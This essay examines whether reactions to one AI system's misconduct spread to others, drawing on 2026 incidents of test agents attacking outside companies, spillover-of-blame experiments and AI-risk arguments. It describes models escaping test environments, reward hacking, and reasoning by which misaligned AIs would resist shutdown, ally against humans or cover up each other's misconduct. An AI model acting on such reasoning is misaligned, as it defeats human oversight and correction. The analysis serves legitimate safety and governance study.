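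The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) asks whether the leading laboratories have crossed a shared threshold of capability. The incidents are weaker evidence of a general danger than the number of developers involved suggests, because they are not all independent. Transformer reports that Anthropic's three cases and a further OpenAI case all happened in tests run by one contractor, Irregular, where the models had internet access by mistake. The shared contractor explains how those models reached the internet, but not why they attacked what they found there.

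Transformer makes a better argument from the British tests. One agent invented false identities even though the models had gone through their developers' alignment training and both companies' written rules prohibited deceiving people.

Only two of the seven models the institute tested took unsanctioned actions. Of the 19 such actions recorded in 122 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. However, most of the 19 actions belonged to one connected series, and some agents picked up instructions that others had left behind, so the runs are not independent measurements of how often each model misbehaves.

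Anthropic tested whether flawed training could produce this conduct. It further trained a model in 80 environments where the model could earn rewards by cheating, then tested it in simulations based partly on the OpenAI and British incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside companies. The same model before the extra training and several of Anthropic's public models all behaved better.

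If other developers get the same result, both readings are partly right. Any company that trains models this way runs the risk, and the care it takes in checking its training affects how bad the problem becomes. Anthropic credits its own checks for its models' better behavior, so a similar experiment by someone else would be more convincing.

### How the incidents score

The table leaves out the June order and the British committee's report because neither was a reaction to these incidents. The search for reactions largely ended in early October and did not cover the EU or Google, so their absence from the table doesn't mean they did nothing. The table counts a bill that has not passed as criticism because it binds no one.

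| Reaction | Reach | Force | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deactivates its prototype | The model itself | Voluntary change | Stated |
| OpenAI pauses training and adds monitoring | The developer's other products | Voluntary change | Stated, alongside Astra's abilities |
| Anthropic reviews its past tests | A named other developer | Voluntary change | Stated |
| Anthropic pauses tests and some training | A named other developer | Voluntary change | Stated, mainly because of its own incidents |
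| AI Security Institute tightens its tests | All developers whose models it tests | Voluntary change | Stated |
| Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | All large developers | Criticism | Stated, but the draft is older |
| Developers make commitments at the White House | Named other developers | Voluntary change | Plausible |
| FTC investigates OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Named other developers | Inquiry | Plausible |
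| California subpoenas OpenAI | The developer's other products | Inquiry | Stated |
| More than 20 attorneys general appeal to Congress | All developers of large models | Criticism | Stated |

Anthropic's review makes this a broad reaction, and the evidence for what prompted the review is stronger than for any earlier change at a rival company. Google, for example, may have capped conversations with Bard because of Sydney, but it never said so.

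The review also complicates the idea of spillover, because when Anthropic was investigated alongside OpenAI, it was answering for its own incidents rather than OpenAI's. It had looked for the same fault and found a related one. A developer that searched just as hard and found nothing would be a clearer test of whether officials punish one company for another's agents.

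## Experiments on whether people blame all AI systems for one

In real incidents, spillover can rarely be distinguished from ordinary suspicion, because an official who investigates several AI companies at once may have evidence against each. Experimenters can distinguish the two by inventing an incident in which only one system misbehaves and then asking people about the others. Two papers report experiments roughly like this, with more than 5,000 participants in total, and both conclude that people hold one AI system's conduct against others.

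These results are limited evidence that people want to punish AI systems broadly. Neither paper's participants were asked whether they wanted to restrict the other systems, and one paper found less spillover when the story attributed the fault to a brand instead of an algorithm.

### An assistant that sabotaged its colleagues

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two online experiments in the United States. In the first, about 720 people read about an office assistant that did calculations, solved problems and looked up information. Some were told it was a chatbot and others that it was a human. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software onto company equipment so that the damage would excuse its unfinished work. This disrupted its colleagues' work and got many of them into trouble. In the other version, the assistant installed ordinary software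 by the usual procedure and nothing went wrong.

Participants then rated how ready the assistant was to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. For example, they rated how likely it was to do something illegal after an authority figure had told it not to. They also answered the same questions about either chatbot assistants or human assistants in general, depending on which story they had read.

The second experiment, with 684 people, used almost the same story but named the assistant Ezal, which a pilot group had found neither very human nor very machine-like. It also widened the groups being rated to "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general", and every participant rated both.

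The table gives average ratings, first after normal behavior and then after sabotage. Each participant read only one version, so a "rise" is the difference in average ratings between two sets of people. The last column divides the rise for the group by the rise for the individual.

| Assistant in the story | Rating of that assistant | Rating of its group | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed chatbot | 2.63 to 4.53 | Chatbot assistants: 2.74 to 3.93 | 63% |
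| Unnamed human | 2.67 to 5.30 | Human assistants: 2.67 to 3.49 | 31% |
| Named AI | 2.38 to 5.17 | AIs in general: 2.51 to 3.61 | 39% |
| Named human | 2.70 to 5.58 | Humans in general: 4.05 to 4.15 | 3% |

The first experiment shows clear spillover from one chatbot to chatbots in general, but it doesn't establish that the spillover is greater for chatbots than for humans. Ratings rose by 1.19 points for chatbot assistants and 0.82 for human assistants, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .07). The gap between 63% and 31% looks larger partly because participants condemned the individual human more than the individual chatbot, which makes the human share smaller. The paper's text says the individual ratings rose more for the chatbot, but its averages contradict that.

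The second experiment showed a significant difference, the "double standard" of the paper's title. Ezal the AI damaged the reputation of AIs in general, but Ezal the human did not change the reputation of humanity.

The phrase describes how far opinions moved, not where they ended up. After reading about the sabotage, participants rated AIs in general at 3.61, while participants who had read about a well-behaved human rated humans in general at 4.05. People apparently already expect quite a lot of immorality from humans, so one more example doesn't change their opinion much.

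The second experiment also changed the assistant's name, the breadth of the group and the number of groups each person rated. Any of these changes could explain why the spillover among humans disappeared. Manoli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism.

The experiment also measured whether participants thought AI systems deserved moral concern, with items such as whether they should be treated with respect. For AIs in general, the average fell from 4.28 to 3.65 after the sabotage story. For humans in general, it fell from 6.59 to 6.34, but that drop was not statistically significant. People who think AI systems deserve less concern may have less reason to object to restrictions on them, although the experiment did not test this.

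The fictional sabotage resembles misaligned behavior more closely than most of the famous chatbot incidents do, because the assistant installed the malware unasked and for a purpose of its own.

### Wrong benefit calculations

The other paper, *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), examines mistakes rather than malice, in 13 studies with 3,724 people on failures of AI in government. In one study, participants read a version of a real news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose allotted home care had dropped from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would miscalculate disability benefits in Kentucky, on a scale where 7 meant likely.

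The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Two similar studies, one with a nationally representative sample and one with people who worked or had trained in technology, also found gaps of about half a point.

The spillover also affected what people said they would do. In a study of parents and pregnant women, participants read that either an algorithm or a person in Michigan had miscalculated payments to poor families. They then rated how willing they would be to apply for the same payments in their own state if it used the same method, algorithm or person, as Michigan. Those who read about the algorithm were less willing to apply. Families put off in this way could miss payments they are entitled to because of another state's software error.

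Everyone in these studies read about a failure. Without a comparison like the one Manoli and colleagues included, the results don't show how much the story changed anyone's expectations. Participants may already have thought that algorithms miscalculate benefits more often than people do. To reduce this problem, several studies told everyone that between 35% and 40% of such calculations were wrong on average, but participants could still have believed that algorithms did worse than that.

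Another study by Longoni and colleagues better addresses whether general distrust of algorithms explains the gap between reactions to an algorithm and to a person. The researchers told some participants that different contractors train the algorithms in different states and that the algorithms have little in common. Among these participants, the gap nearly disappeared (4.64 against 4.45), whereas general distrust should have kept it in place. However, the researchers also told them outright that it would be hard to put these algorithms in one group, which comes close to telling them the answer.

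### Why people generalize

Longoni and colleagues think people generalize because AI systems seem alike to them. Psychologists have long found that people see members of other groups as more similar to each other than members of their own, and algorithms are an extreme case of another group. In a study of 502 people, participants rated the similarity among algorithms that do this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7, and among people who do it at 4.46. Statistically, this difference accounted for most of the gap in expected errors. But participants rated similarity after predicting the errors, so some may have been justifying their predictions.

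Three changes to the story reduced the spillover. Participants rated how likely the next algorithm, or the next brand, was to get the calculations wrong.

| Change to the story | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithms have little in common | 5.28 | 4.64 |
| A person makes the final decision in the second state | 5.39 | 4.30 |
| The failure belongs to a brand, and people judge another brand | 5.14 | 4.21 |

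The human oversight result is weak evidence about perceived similarity, because anyone would expect fewer mistakes when a person can catch the algorithm's errors. The brand result is more interesting, since people attributed the brand's failure mainly to human decisions, and real chatbots have brands. Spillover was also stronger among people who were uncomfortable with new technology. Among those most comfortable with it, spillover did not differ significantly between algorithms and people.

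Inexperience with AI systems may matter as much as perceived similarity. Manoli and colleagues speculate that people haven't used AI systems enough to form stable moral views of them. If so, generalizing from one case may be quite reasonable. Someone who has used only one chatbot may learn far more about chatbots from a second than someone who has met thousands of people learns about humanity from one saboteur. If this explanation is right, spillover should shrink as people get used to several companies' products.

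Longoni and colleagues tested participants' knowledge of AI with a 16-question quiz, and the score made no difference to the spillover. But the quiz covered general facts about AI and algorithms, and they acknowledge that it did not capture everyday experience with such products. The paper also appeared online in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, so few of its participants can have compared rival chatbots the way many people do now.

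People can distinguish between kinds of AI. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) asked participants to rate how much 14 AI systems could think, feel and act morally, and found enough variation to warn against treating AI as a single category. But a chatbot is easier to tell from a self-driving car than from another chatbot, so this is only partial evidence against the idea that people see all AI systems as the same.

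Another possible cause is that people judge AI by human standards of difficulty. Raux and Dreyfuss, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?*, found that people infer too much when an AI system fails at something humans find easy. Bing failed in this way in 2023 when it insisted that the year was 2022. A human who didn't know the year would probably be bad at many other things, but that inference doesn't hold for a language model.

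People only partly carry their judgment of an AI from one task to another, even when the same system does both. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. When someone's estimate of its accuracy on one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next task was only 3 to 4 points higher. Participants also revised their estimates at about half the speed the evidence warranted.

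Spillover between systems also occurs when people try the systems themselves instead of reading about them. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that one algorithm's poor performance put people off unrelated ones, according to the summary by Biswas and colleagues, seemingly because people lost confidence in what humans and AI could achieve together. People could lose that confidence without believing that the algorithms are alike.

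### Evidence from real companies

Most of these experiments used invented or unnamed systems. Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, instead discuss named companies that suffered "guilt by association". They argue that a crisis spreads to another company when both people readily connect it with the one in trouble and the failure seems to reveal a problem with the whole category. In one of their examples, a Cruise robotaxi seriously injured a pedestrian. They write that cities then suspended approvals for other robotaxi companies.

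The second condition fits the contrast between faults in one company's instructions and faults in common training methods. However, the examples are illustrations, not measurements, and at least one is doubtful. Wang and Laufer claim that the Cruise accident lowered the share prices of Waymo and Zoox, but both were subsidiaries with no publicly traded shares of their own.

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. The published summary does not include the effect on competitors, which would help show whether investors' reactions spread beyond the company that failed.

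Surveys taken before and after an incident would be better evidence than case histories. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a Swiss survey and finds lower acceptance of AI in the second, but the event between them was the arrival of ChatGPT and similar tools, not a scandal.

The polling company Morning Consult comes closer, because it asks Americans about named AI brands throughout the year. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) compares net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it, in April 2025 and April 2026. Both of Grok's major scandals happened between those dates.

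| Brand | Change in net trust, in points |
|---|---|
| xAI | −5.5 |
| Perplexity AI | −5.4 |
| Meta AI | −5.0 |
| Character.AI | −2.5 |
| OpenAI | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek AI | −1.5 |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.6 |
| Apple Intelligence | +1.2 |
| Anthropic | +1.4 |
| Gemini | +6.0 |

xAI, Grok's developer, lost the most, as one would expect if people blamed it for Grok. But Perplexity, which had no part in the Grok scandals, lost almost as much, and Gemini, a direct competitor, gained more than xAI lost. If people had simply held Grok's conduct against all chatbots, Gemini should not have gained.

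The timing also fits poorly with strong spillover. Average net trust in these ten brands rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to about 12 in October, even though Grok praised Hitler in July. The average then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin notes that the decline coincided with layoffs that companies attributed to AI, mental-health and privacy incidents involving several chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes. Grok's sexualized images may have contributed, but the decline seems to have begun before them. The decline was also much steeper among Democrats than Republicans, so politics probably affected how people reacted to the news.

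These figures can't isolate the effect of any one incident. Another limit is that in March and April 2026, 80% of Americans had no opinion of xAI and 73% had none of Anthropic. Some of these people must have known of Grok without knowing who made it. They might blame "AI" in general because they didn't know which company to blame, and a survey about brands would miss that.

Even people who follow the news may struggle to judge whether other AI systems share a fault. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey based on real incidents, found that participants widely recognized failures visible in a system's output, such as false statements, but were often unaware of failures that began with a developer's choices, such as how it collected data. Those choices often determine whether a rival's system has the same problem.

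### From attitudes to official action

The broad attitudes found in the experiments can coexist with narrow official action, partly because the experiments leave out the company. Ezal has no manufacturer, owner or history, so participants can blame either Ezal or AIs in general. When Grok misbehaved, people could also blame xAI, X or Elon Musk. Earlier research that Manoli and colleagues cite found that people blame service robots less than the firms that use them. The lower spillover between brands also suggests that the company affects where people place blame.

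A closer test would name real chatbots. Researchers could tell some participants that a fault came from one company's instructions and others that it came from a training method most companies use, then ask whether rival companies should face new rules. If both groups gave the same answers, people would be extending blame to rivals regardless of the cause.

Participants also gave their ratings within minutes of reading the story, while an investigation or a law takes months or years. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* found that people penalized inaccurate algorithms heavily at first, but that this penalty tended to fade over the following days. That study was about whether people took an algorithm's advice. Moral disapproval may last longer, but Manoli and colleagues did not question their participants again later.

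Disapproval doesn't necessarily lead people to demand restrictions. After the sabotage story, the average rating of AIs in general was still below the middle of the scale. Morning Consult found that the share of Americans who said they used AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, including the months when trust was falling. People who use a product they distrust may prefer fixing it to banning it.

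Officials who enforce existing laws also have to identify a company, a duty and a breach, and general distrust of AI systems doesn't help them do that. The European Commission could question X about Grok, but it could not have opened a case against AI systems in general, however many Europeans distrusted them. Legislators can write a rule for every company without proving that any of them did wrong, so broad attitudes are more likely to influence new laws than investigations.

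New laws can pass without the public turning against every chatbot. In Britain, net trust in ChatGPT and Gemini rose by 4.6 points each between April 2025 and April 2026. At the end of that period, after the scandal over Grok's images, Parliament gave ministers the power to regulate both.

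## Would reactions to more dangerous behavior spread further?

The agents that broke into outside companies' systems in 2026 were trying to finish a test. A system that deliberately worked against the people in charge of it would be more dangerous, and nobody has yet seen how officials would respond to one. Some writers on AI risk expect the response to be a crackdown on AI in general. If AI systems expected that too, each might have a reason to resist humans even when another system was at fault.

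### A shared interest in resisting humans

The argument has four premises:

1. Misaligned AI systems want to avoid shutdown and retraining, because either could stop them from achieving their aims.
2. Humans who catch one such system will also act against others.
3. The other systems foresee this.
4. They therefore gain by joining forces against humans, even if their own aims conflict.

The incidents since 2016 are evidence about how humans react, not about what misaligned systems would want or foresee, or whose side they would take.

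An AI system would not always have a strong reason to avoid shutdown. If it expects its developer to replace it with a similar model, it may lose little, because the replacement would pursue the same aims. It would lose more if retraining changed those aims or if a ban left it without a successor.

The LessWrong essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. It responds to a proposal for controlling superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than people, by having them supervise each other. According to the proposal, each system should be willing to report the others because their aims conflict.

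The essay gives several reasons this would fail. As systems got better at reasoning, their methods would become more alike, so each could predict the others' choices by examining its own. They might then cooperate without communicating. They might also learn to specify their aims exactly, which would let them build a joint successor that pursued a weighted mix of those aims. Humans couldn't join either arrangement, because they would not reason the same way and could not check the successor's aims.

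The essay describes both ideas as plausible but unnecessary. Its main argument is that powerful parties can negotiate with each other faster than with weaker ones. In its hypothetical example, a tribe tries to play two rival colonial powers against each other. The rivals meet many times between the tribe's meetings with one of them, and they eventually agree on terms that leave the tribe out.

Colonizers often fought each other and recruited local allies, which weakens the colonial example. A commenter on the essay argued that partly aligned systems would form a coalition with humans, and that misaligned systems might then unite in response.

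In the essay, AI systems unite because humans hold resources the systems want and are poor negotiating partners. Collective punishment plays no part in the argument. If the essay is right, an alliance could form even if humans punished only guilty systems, so the narrow reactions to Tay and Grok are not evidence against its argument.

In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) discusses collective punishment but doubts that it would produce an alliance. The title refers to a video game player who charges in before his team is ready. In a simple simulation, 1,000 hostile AI systems each estimate how many years they need to prepare an attack on humanity. The estimates average 10 years, which is the correct answer, with a standard deviation of 2. The most overconfident system attacks first, usually after about 3.8 years, when it is far from ready.

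titotal expects failed attacks like this to frighten people into a crackdown, and suggests that other hostile systems might attack in desperation because they see it coming. In one imagined scenario, a system that is supposed to build a car factory secretly builds a biological laboratory and kills several people to hide it. When the news breaks, several dozen apparently well-behaved systems go rogue at once.

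Each system attacks because it is running out of time, without coordinating with the others. titotal thinks a conspiracy would be hard to maintain, because even a rational system couldn't be sure the others were rational, and a system could gain a lot by betraying the plot. The prediction that attacks will come early and fail depends on there being many plotters. With only three, the first attacker in the simulation had a fair chance of being ready.

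| Source | Systems want to avoid shutdown | Humans punish other systems too | Systems foresee this | Systems gain by uniting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Common-Sense Case* | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Stated, because they negotiate better with each other |
| titotal | Stated | Stated | Stated | Doubted |

### Measuring the danger to other systems

Suppose different companies make AI systems A and B. The correlation between reactions to them is the chance that humans restrict B if A misbehaves, minus the chance that they restrict B if A does not.

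An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Humans have a 5% chance of restricting B even if A behaves well. A broad reaction to A's misbehavior would raise that to 40%, and 3 in 10 incidents cause a broad reaction. After the other 7 in 10, B's chance stays at 5%. If A misbehaves, B's overall chance of restriction is:

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 12% + 3.5% = 15.5%

The correlation is 15.5 minus 5, or 10.5 percentage points. A quicker way to get this is to multiply the share of incidents that cause a broad reaction (0.3) by the danger that such a reaction adds (35 percentage points).

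The correlation can also be negative. After a narrow reaction, customers might switch to B, and officials might praise its developer for being more careful. Suppose this lowered B's chance of restriction to 3%, and only 1 in 20 incidents caused a broad reaction. B's overall chance would then be 4.85%, slightly lower than if A had behaved well.

Even a large correlation could arise without humans punishing B for A's conduct, because A and B may share a fault and officials may restrict B when it soon misbehaves too. Anthropic's agents, for example, had caused their own incidents before officials investigated the company alongside OpenAI. A shared fault gives B no reason to protect A, because B would get into trouble even if A were never caught. The shared-interest argument depends on the part of the correlation that comes from humans holding A's conduct against B.

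### Would shared punishment make systems allies?

If A's misconduct endangers B, B can protect itself by preventing the misconduct. Joining A is much riskier. Using the same invented numbers, suppose A is planning an attack that would fail without B's help. If B stays out, its chance of restriction is 15.5%. If B joins and the attack fails, B will almost certainly be restricted, so joining is safer only if the attack has more than an 84.5% chance of success. If B could quietly stop A before anyone became alarmed, its chance of restriction would stay at 5%, and joining would be safer only if the attack had more than a 95% chance of success.

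The calculation includes only B's safety. A system that cared enormously about its aims might accept far worse odds, and titotal imagines one that values victory so highly that it attacks with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. But such a system would have that motive to attack even if humans never punished one system for another's conduct.

Reporting A is less clearly in B's interest than stopping A. A report tells humans that an AI system has misbehaved, which could set off the reaction B fears. B has a better reason to report A if humans reward B for doing so, or if a foiled plot alarms them less than a successful one. If A has already done something harmful and nobody has noticed, B may be safer keeping quiet. Collective punishment could therefore encourage cover-ups even among systems that would never join an attack.

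Humans could weaken that motive by promising to spare systems that report others. Contracts and courts can back such a promise, but they wouldn't enforce a deal between two systems plotting to break the law. The promise would help only if the systems believed it, and a general ban after the first serious incident would give them good reason to doubt it.

When one AI is disgraced, another AI's developer may also benefit. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After the attack by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that companies need open-weight models to defend themselves. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that leading American models had refused some of Hugging Face's defensive requests because the requests resembled attacks, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight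 model.

They write that Hugging Face needed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to fend off the attack. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes this and explains that the model only analyzed the records afterward. Either way, people used the misconduct of OpenAI's models to argue for using another company's.

Governments might draw the opposite conclusion. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Kahn and Forlini that governments were more likely to restrict open models than to encourage more with advanced hacking abilities. Restricting open models would be a strikingly broad reaction, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were not open.

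The type of restriction matters too. Most of the broad rules that followed earlier chatbot incidents dealt with things like sexualized images and warning labels, and would do little to hinder a misaligned system with a hidden long-term aim. The AI Kill Switch Act would threaten such a system more directly, although the government could order a shutdown only in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

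The US government has already caused one temporary shutdown. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Kahn and Forlini report that Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own employees. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards.

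Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to hold back the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two rivals faced restrictions within weeks of each other, which suggests a correlated reaction, though officials had been worried about the hacking abilities of advanced models since Anthropic introduced Mythos in April and may have had separate concerns about OpenAI's model. The concern about Fable was also that people could misuse it, not that it had pursued aims of its own.

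### Reasons to expect broader reactions

More serious incidents could increase the correlation by causing broad reactions more often or by making them harsher. If 3 in 10 incidents still caused a broad reaction, but that reaction raised B's chance of restriction to 80% instead of 40%, the correlation would rise from 10.5 to 22.5 points.

One reason to expect reactions to more dangerous behavior to spread further is that serious misalignment would probably come from methods that developers share. xAI could delete the instructions it blamed for Grok's Hitler posts, but editing a prompt can't remove a model's hidden aim. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face attack was clear evidence that society doesn't know how to make such agents fully safe. If he is right, officials have a reason to restrict every developer of similar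 agents.

Fear could also make reactions broader. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a LessWrong post, compares a future AI disaster to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody could conclusively attribute a death to the accident, but the post argues that it led to rules that made new American reactors uneconomical to build. titotal makes a similar point about Chernobyl and about airport security after the September 11 attacks.

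The nuclear comparison has limits. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that military nuclear programs largely escaped the restrictions. A similar reaction to AI might keep powerful models from the public while companies and armies continued to develop them. Others pointed out that research could move to countries with weaker rules.

Officials can act more quickly if they already have a law or an institution to use. Governments agreed on two international conventions within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could draft them. AI has no body of comparable standing. But American legislators have an obvious gap in the law to fill, as Britain's did after the scandal over Grok's images. The legal research group LawAI found that state laws on reporting AI incidents arguably did not require OpenAI to disclose the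 Hugging Face attack.

Repeated incidents may have a cumulative effect. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face attack might not lead to regulation on its own, but it came only months after Mythos had alarmed policymakers. Assuming a constant 3-in-10 chance of a broad reaction is therefore too simple, because an incident that officials would have ignored in 2025 might lead to a law after two or three others.

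### Reasons to expect narrow reactions, or none

Competition may keep developers from slowing down even when an incident frightens them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which a disaster harms the winning and losing companies equally.

In a simplified version, a company thinks its own system would be safe with probability *p* and its rival's with probability *r*, and a disaster would cause it a loss of *D*. Its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*D* if it wins the race and (1 − *r*)*D* if its rival wins, so winning reduces its expected loss by (*p* − *r*)*D*. If the company considers both systems equally safe, that reduction is zero, and learning that disasters are worse than it thought gives it no reason to slow down. If it trusts its own system more than its rival's, learning this gives it a stronger reason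 to hurry.

The paper concludes that a warning shot will not change the race by itself. It would have to be severe enough to lead to rules such as liability, which would make developers pay for the harm they cause. The model assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, so a developer that delays at all risks losing nearly everything. Real companies have more room to be careful. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack.

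Competition can also make companies more willing to accept a rule that binds everyone. *Highlights From The Discourse* estimates that removing any single company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, because its staff and computing power would go elsewhere. A company worried about the danger therefore has reason to want its rivals to slow down too. After the attack, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI laboratories signed "Pacing The Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

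Such an agreement would also have to include China, and each country would need tools to check that the other was complying. The employees asked for help developing those tools, which would be only an early step toward a pause.

Dependence on AI is another obstacle. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that an incident leads to restrictions only if people become hostile to further AI development. After a major cyberattack, they may instead want more AI to defend themselves. The reaction to the Hugging Face attack partly fits this prediction. A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pushing for a speedy rollout of its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

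People may also blame only one company. On August 3, leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. Anthropic had disclosed its own incidents four days earlier, but *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, describes both letters as directed at OpenAI. It suggests that OpenAI's case may have been seen as more serious because its model had found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Other officials later investigated both companies.

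In a real disaster, people might not agree that AI was the cause. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines such a case in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. An AI system kills thousands of intensive care patients because it has decided that their deaths would minimize cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power failure and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. Elmore argues that people recognize a warning only if they already understand the danger and know what to do about it.

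*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) is the best-known argument for expecting little reaction. It argues that governments did too little to prevent future pandemics even after the warning of COVID-19. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* replies that after an AI disaster, unlike after COVID-19, the public would have an industry to blame. That reply is convincing only when the cause is clear, as it was at Hugging Face but would not be in Elmore's hospitals.

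### The warning-shot debate after Hugging Face

Early writers on AI safety often assumed that a catastrophe would come with no useful warning. *Preparing for a warning shot* considers this less plausible now, partly because AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a misaligned system may reveal its misalignment by failing at something. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is less hopeful. It argues that a superintelligent system would not make the clumsy mistakes that give people a second chance, so any clear warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker system.

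The months before the Hugging Face attack suggest that seriousness alone doesn't determine how people react. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists earlier incidents that drew little response:

- In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The main response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.
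- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.
- In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had escaped a test environment and, without instructions, posted on public web pages. The disclosure was deep inside a 244-page report.

The Mexican attack did more obvious damage than the one on Hugging Face, but a person had directed it, so the public could blame a criminal. The Mythos escape is a closer comparison. The essay suggests that the later incidents may have gotten more attention partly because the companies themselves stressed how important they were. If so, a developer can influence how far a reaction spreads by deciding how prominently to report its failure. A developer that expects a general crackdown has less reason to publicize its failures.

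*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions for a successful warning, including a sudden event, a clear link to AI and a policy that is ready to adopt. After applying most of them to pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on infrastructure, it concludes that there may never be a warning that produces an adequate response. But it leaves fully autonomous rogue systems, which matter most to the shared-interest argument, for future research.

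The essay also sets a high standard, a response strong enough to prevent superintelligence. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* similarly calls a warning convincing only if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. A far weaker reaction can still restrict many systems. Mandatory shutdown controls, for example, might do little to prevent a catastrophe but would matter a great deal to a system trying to avoid shutdown.

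By mid-September 2026, Congress had not agreed on general safety rules and President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A bipartisan group of three senators was negotiating an AI safety bill. Their main motivation was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, according to a Semafor report cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. So even if the bill passed, it would be weak evidence that the behavior of OpenAI's models had led to rules for other companies' models.
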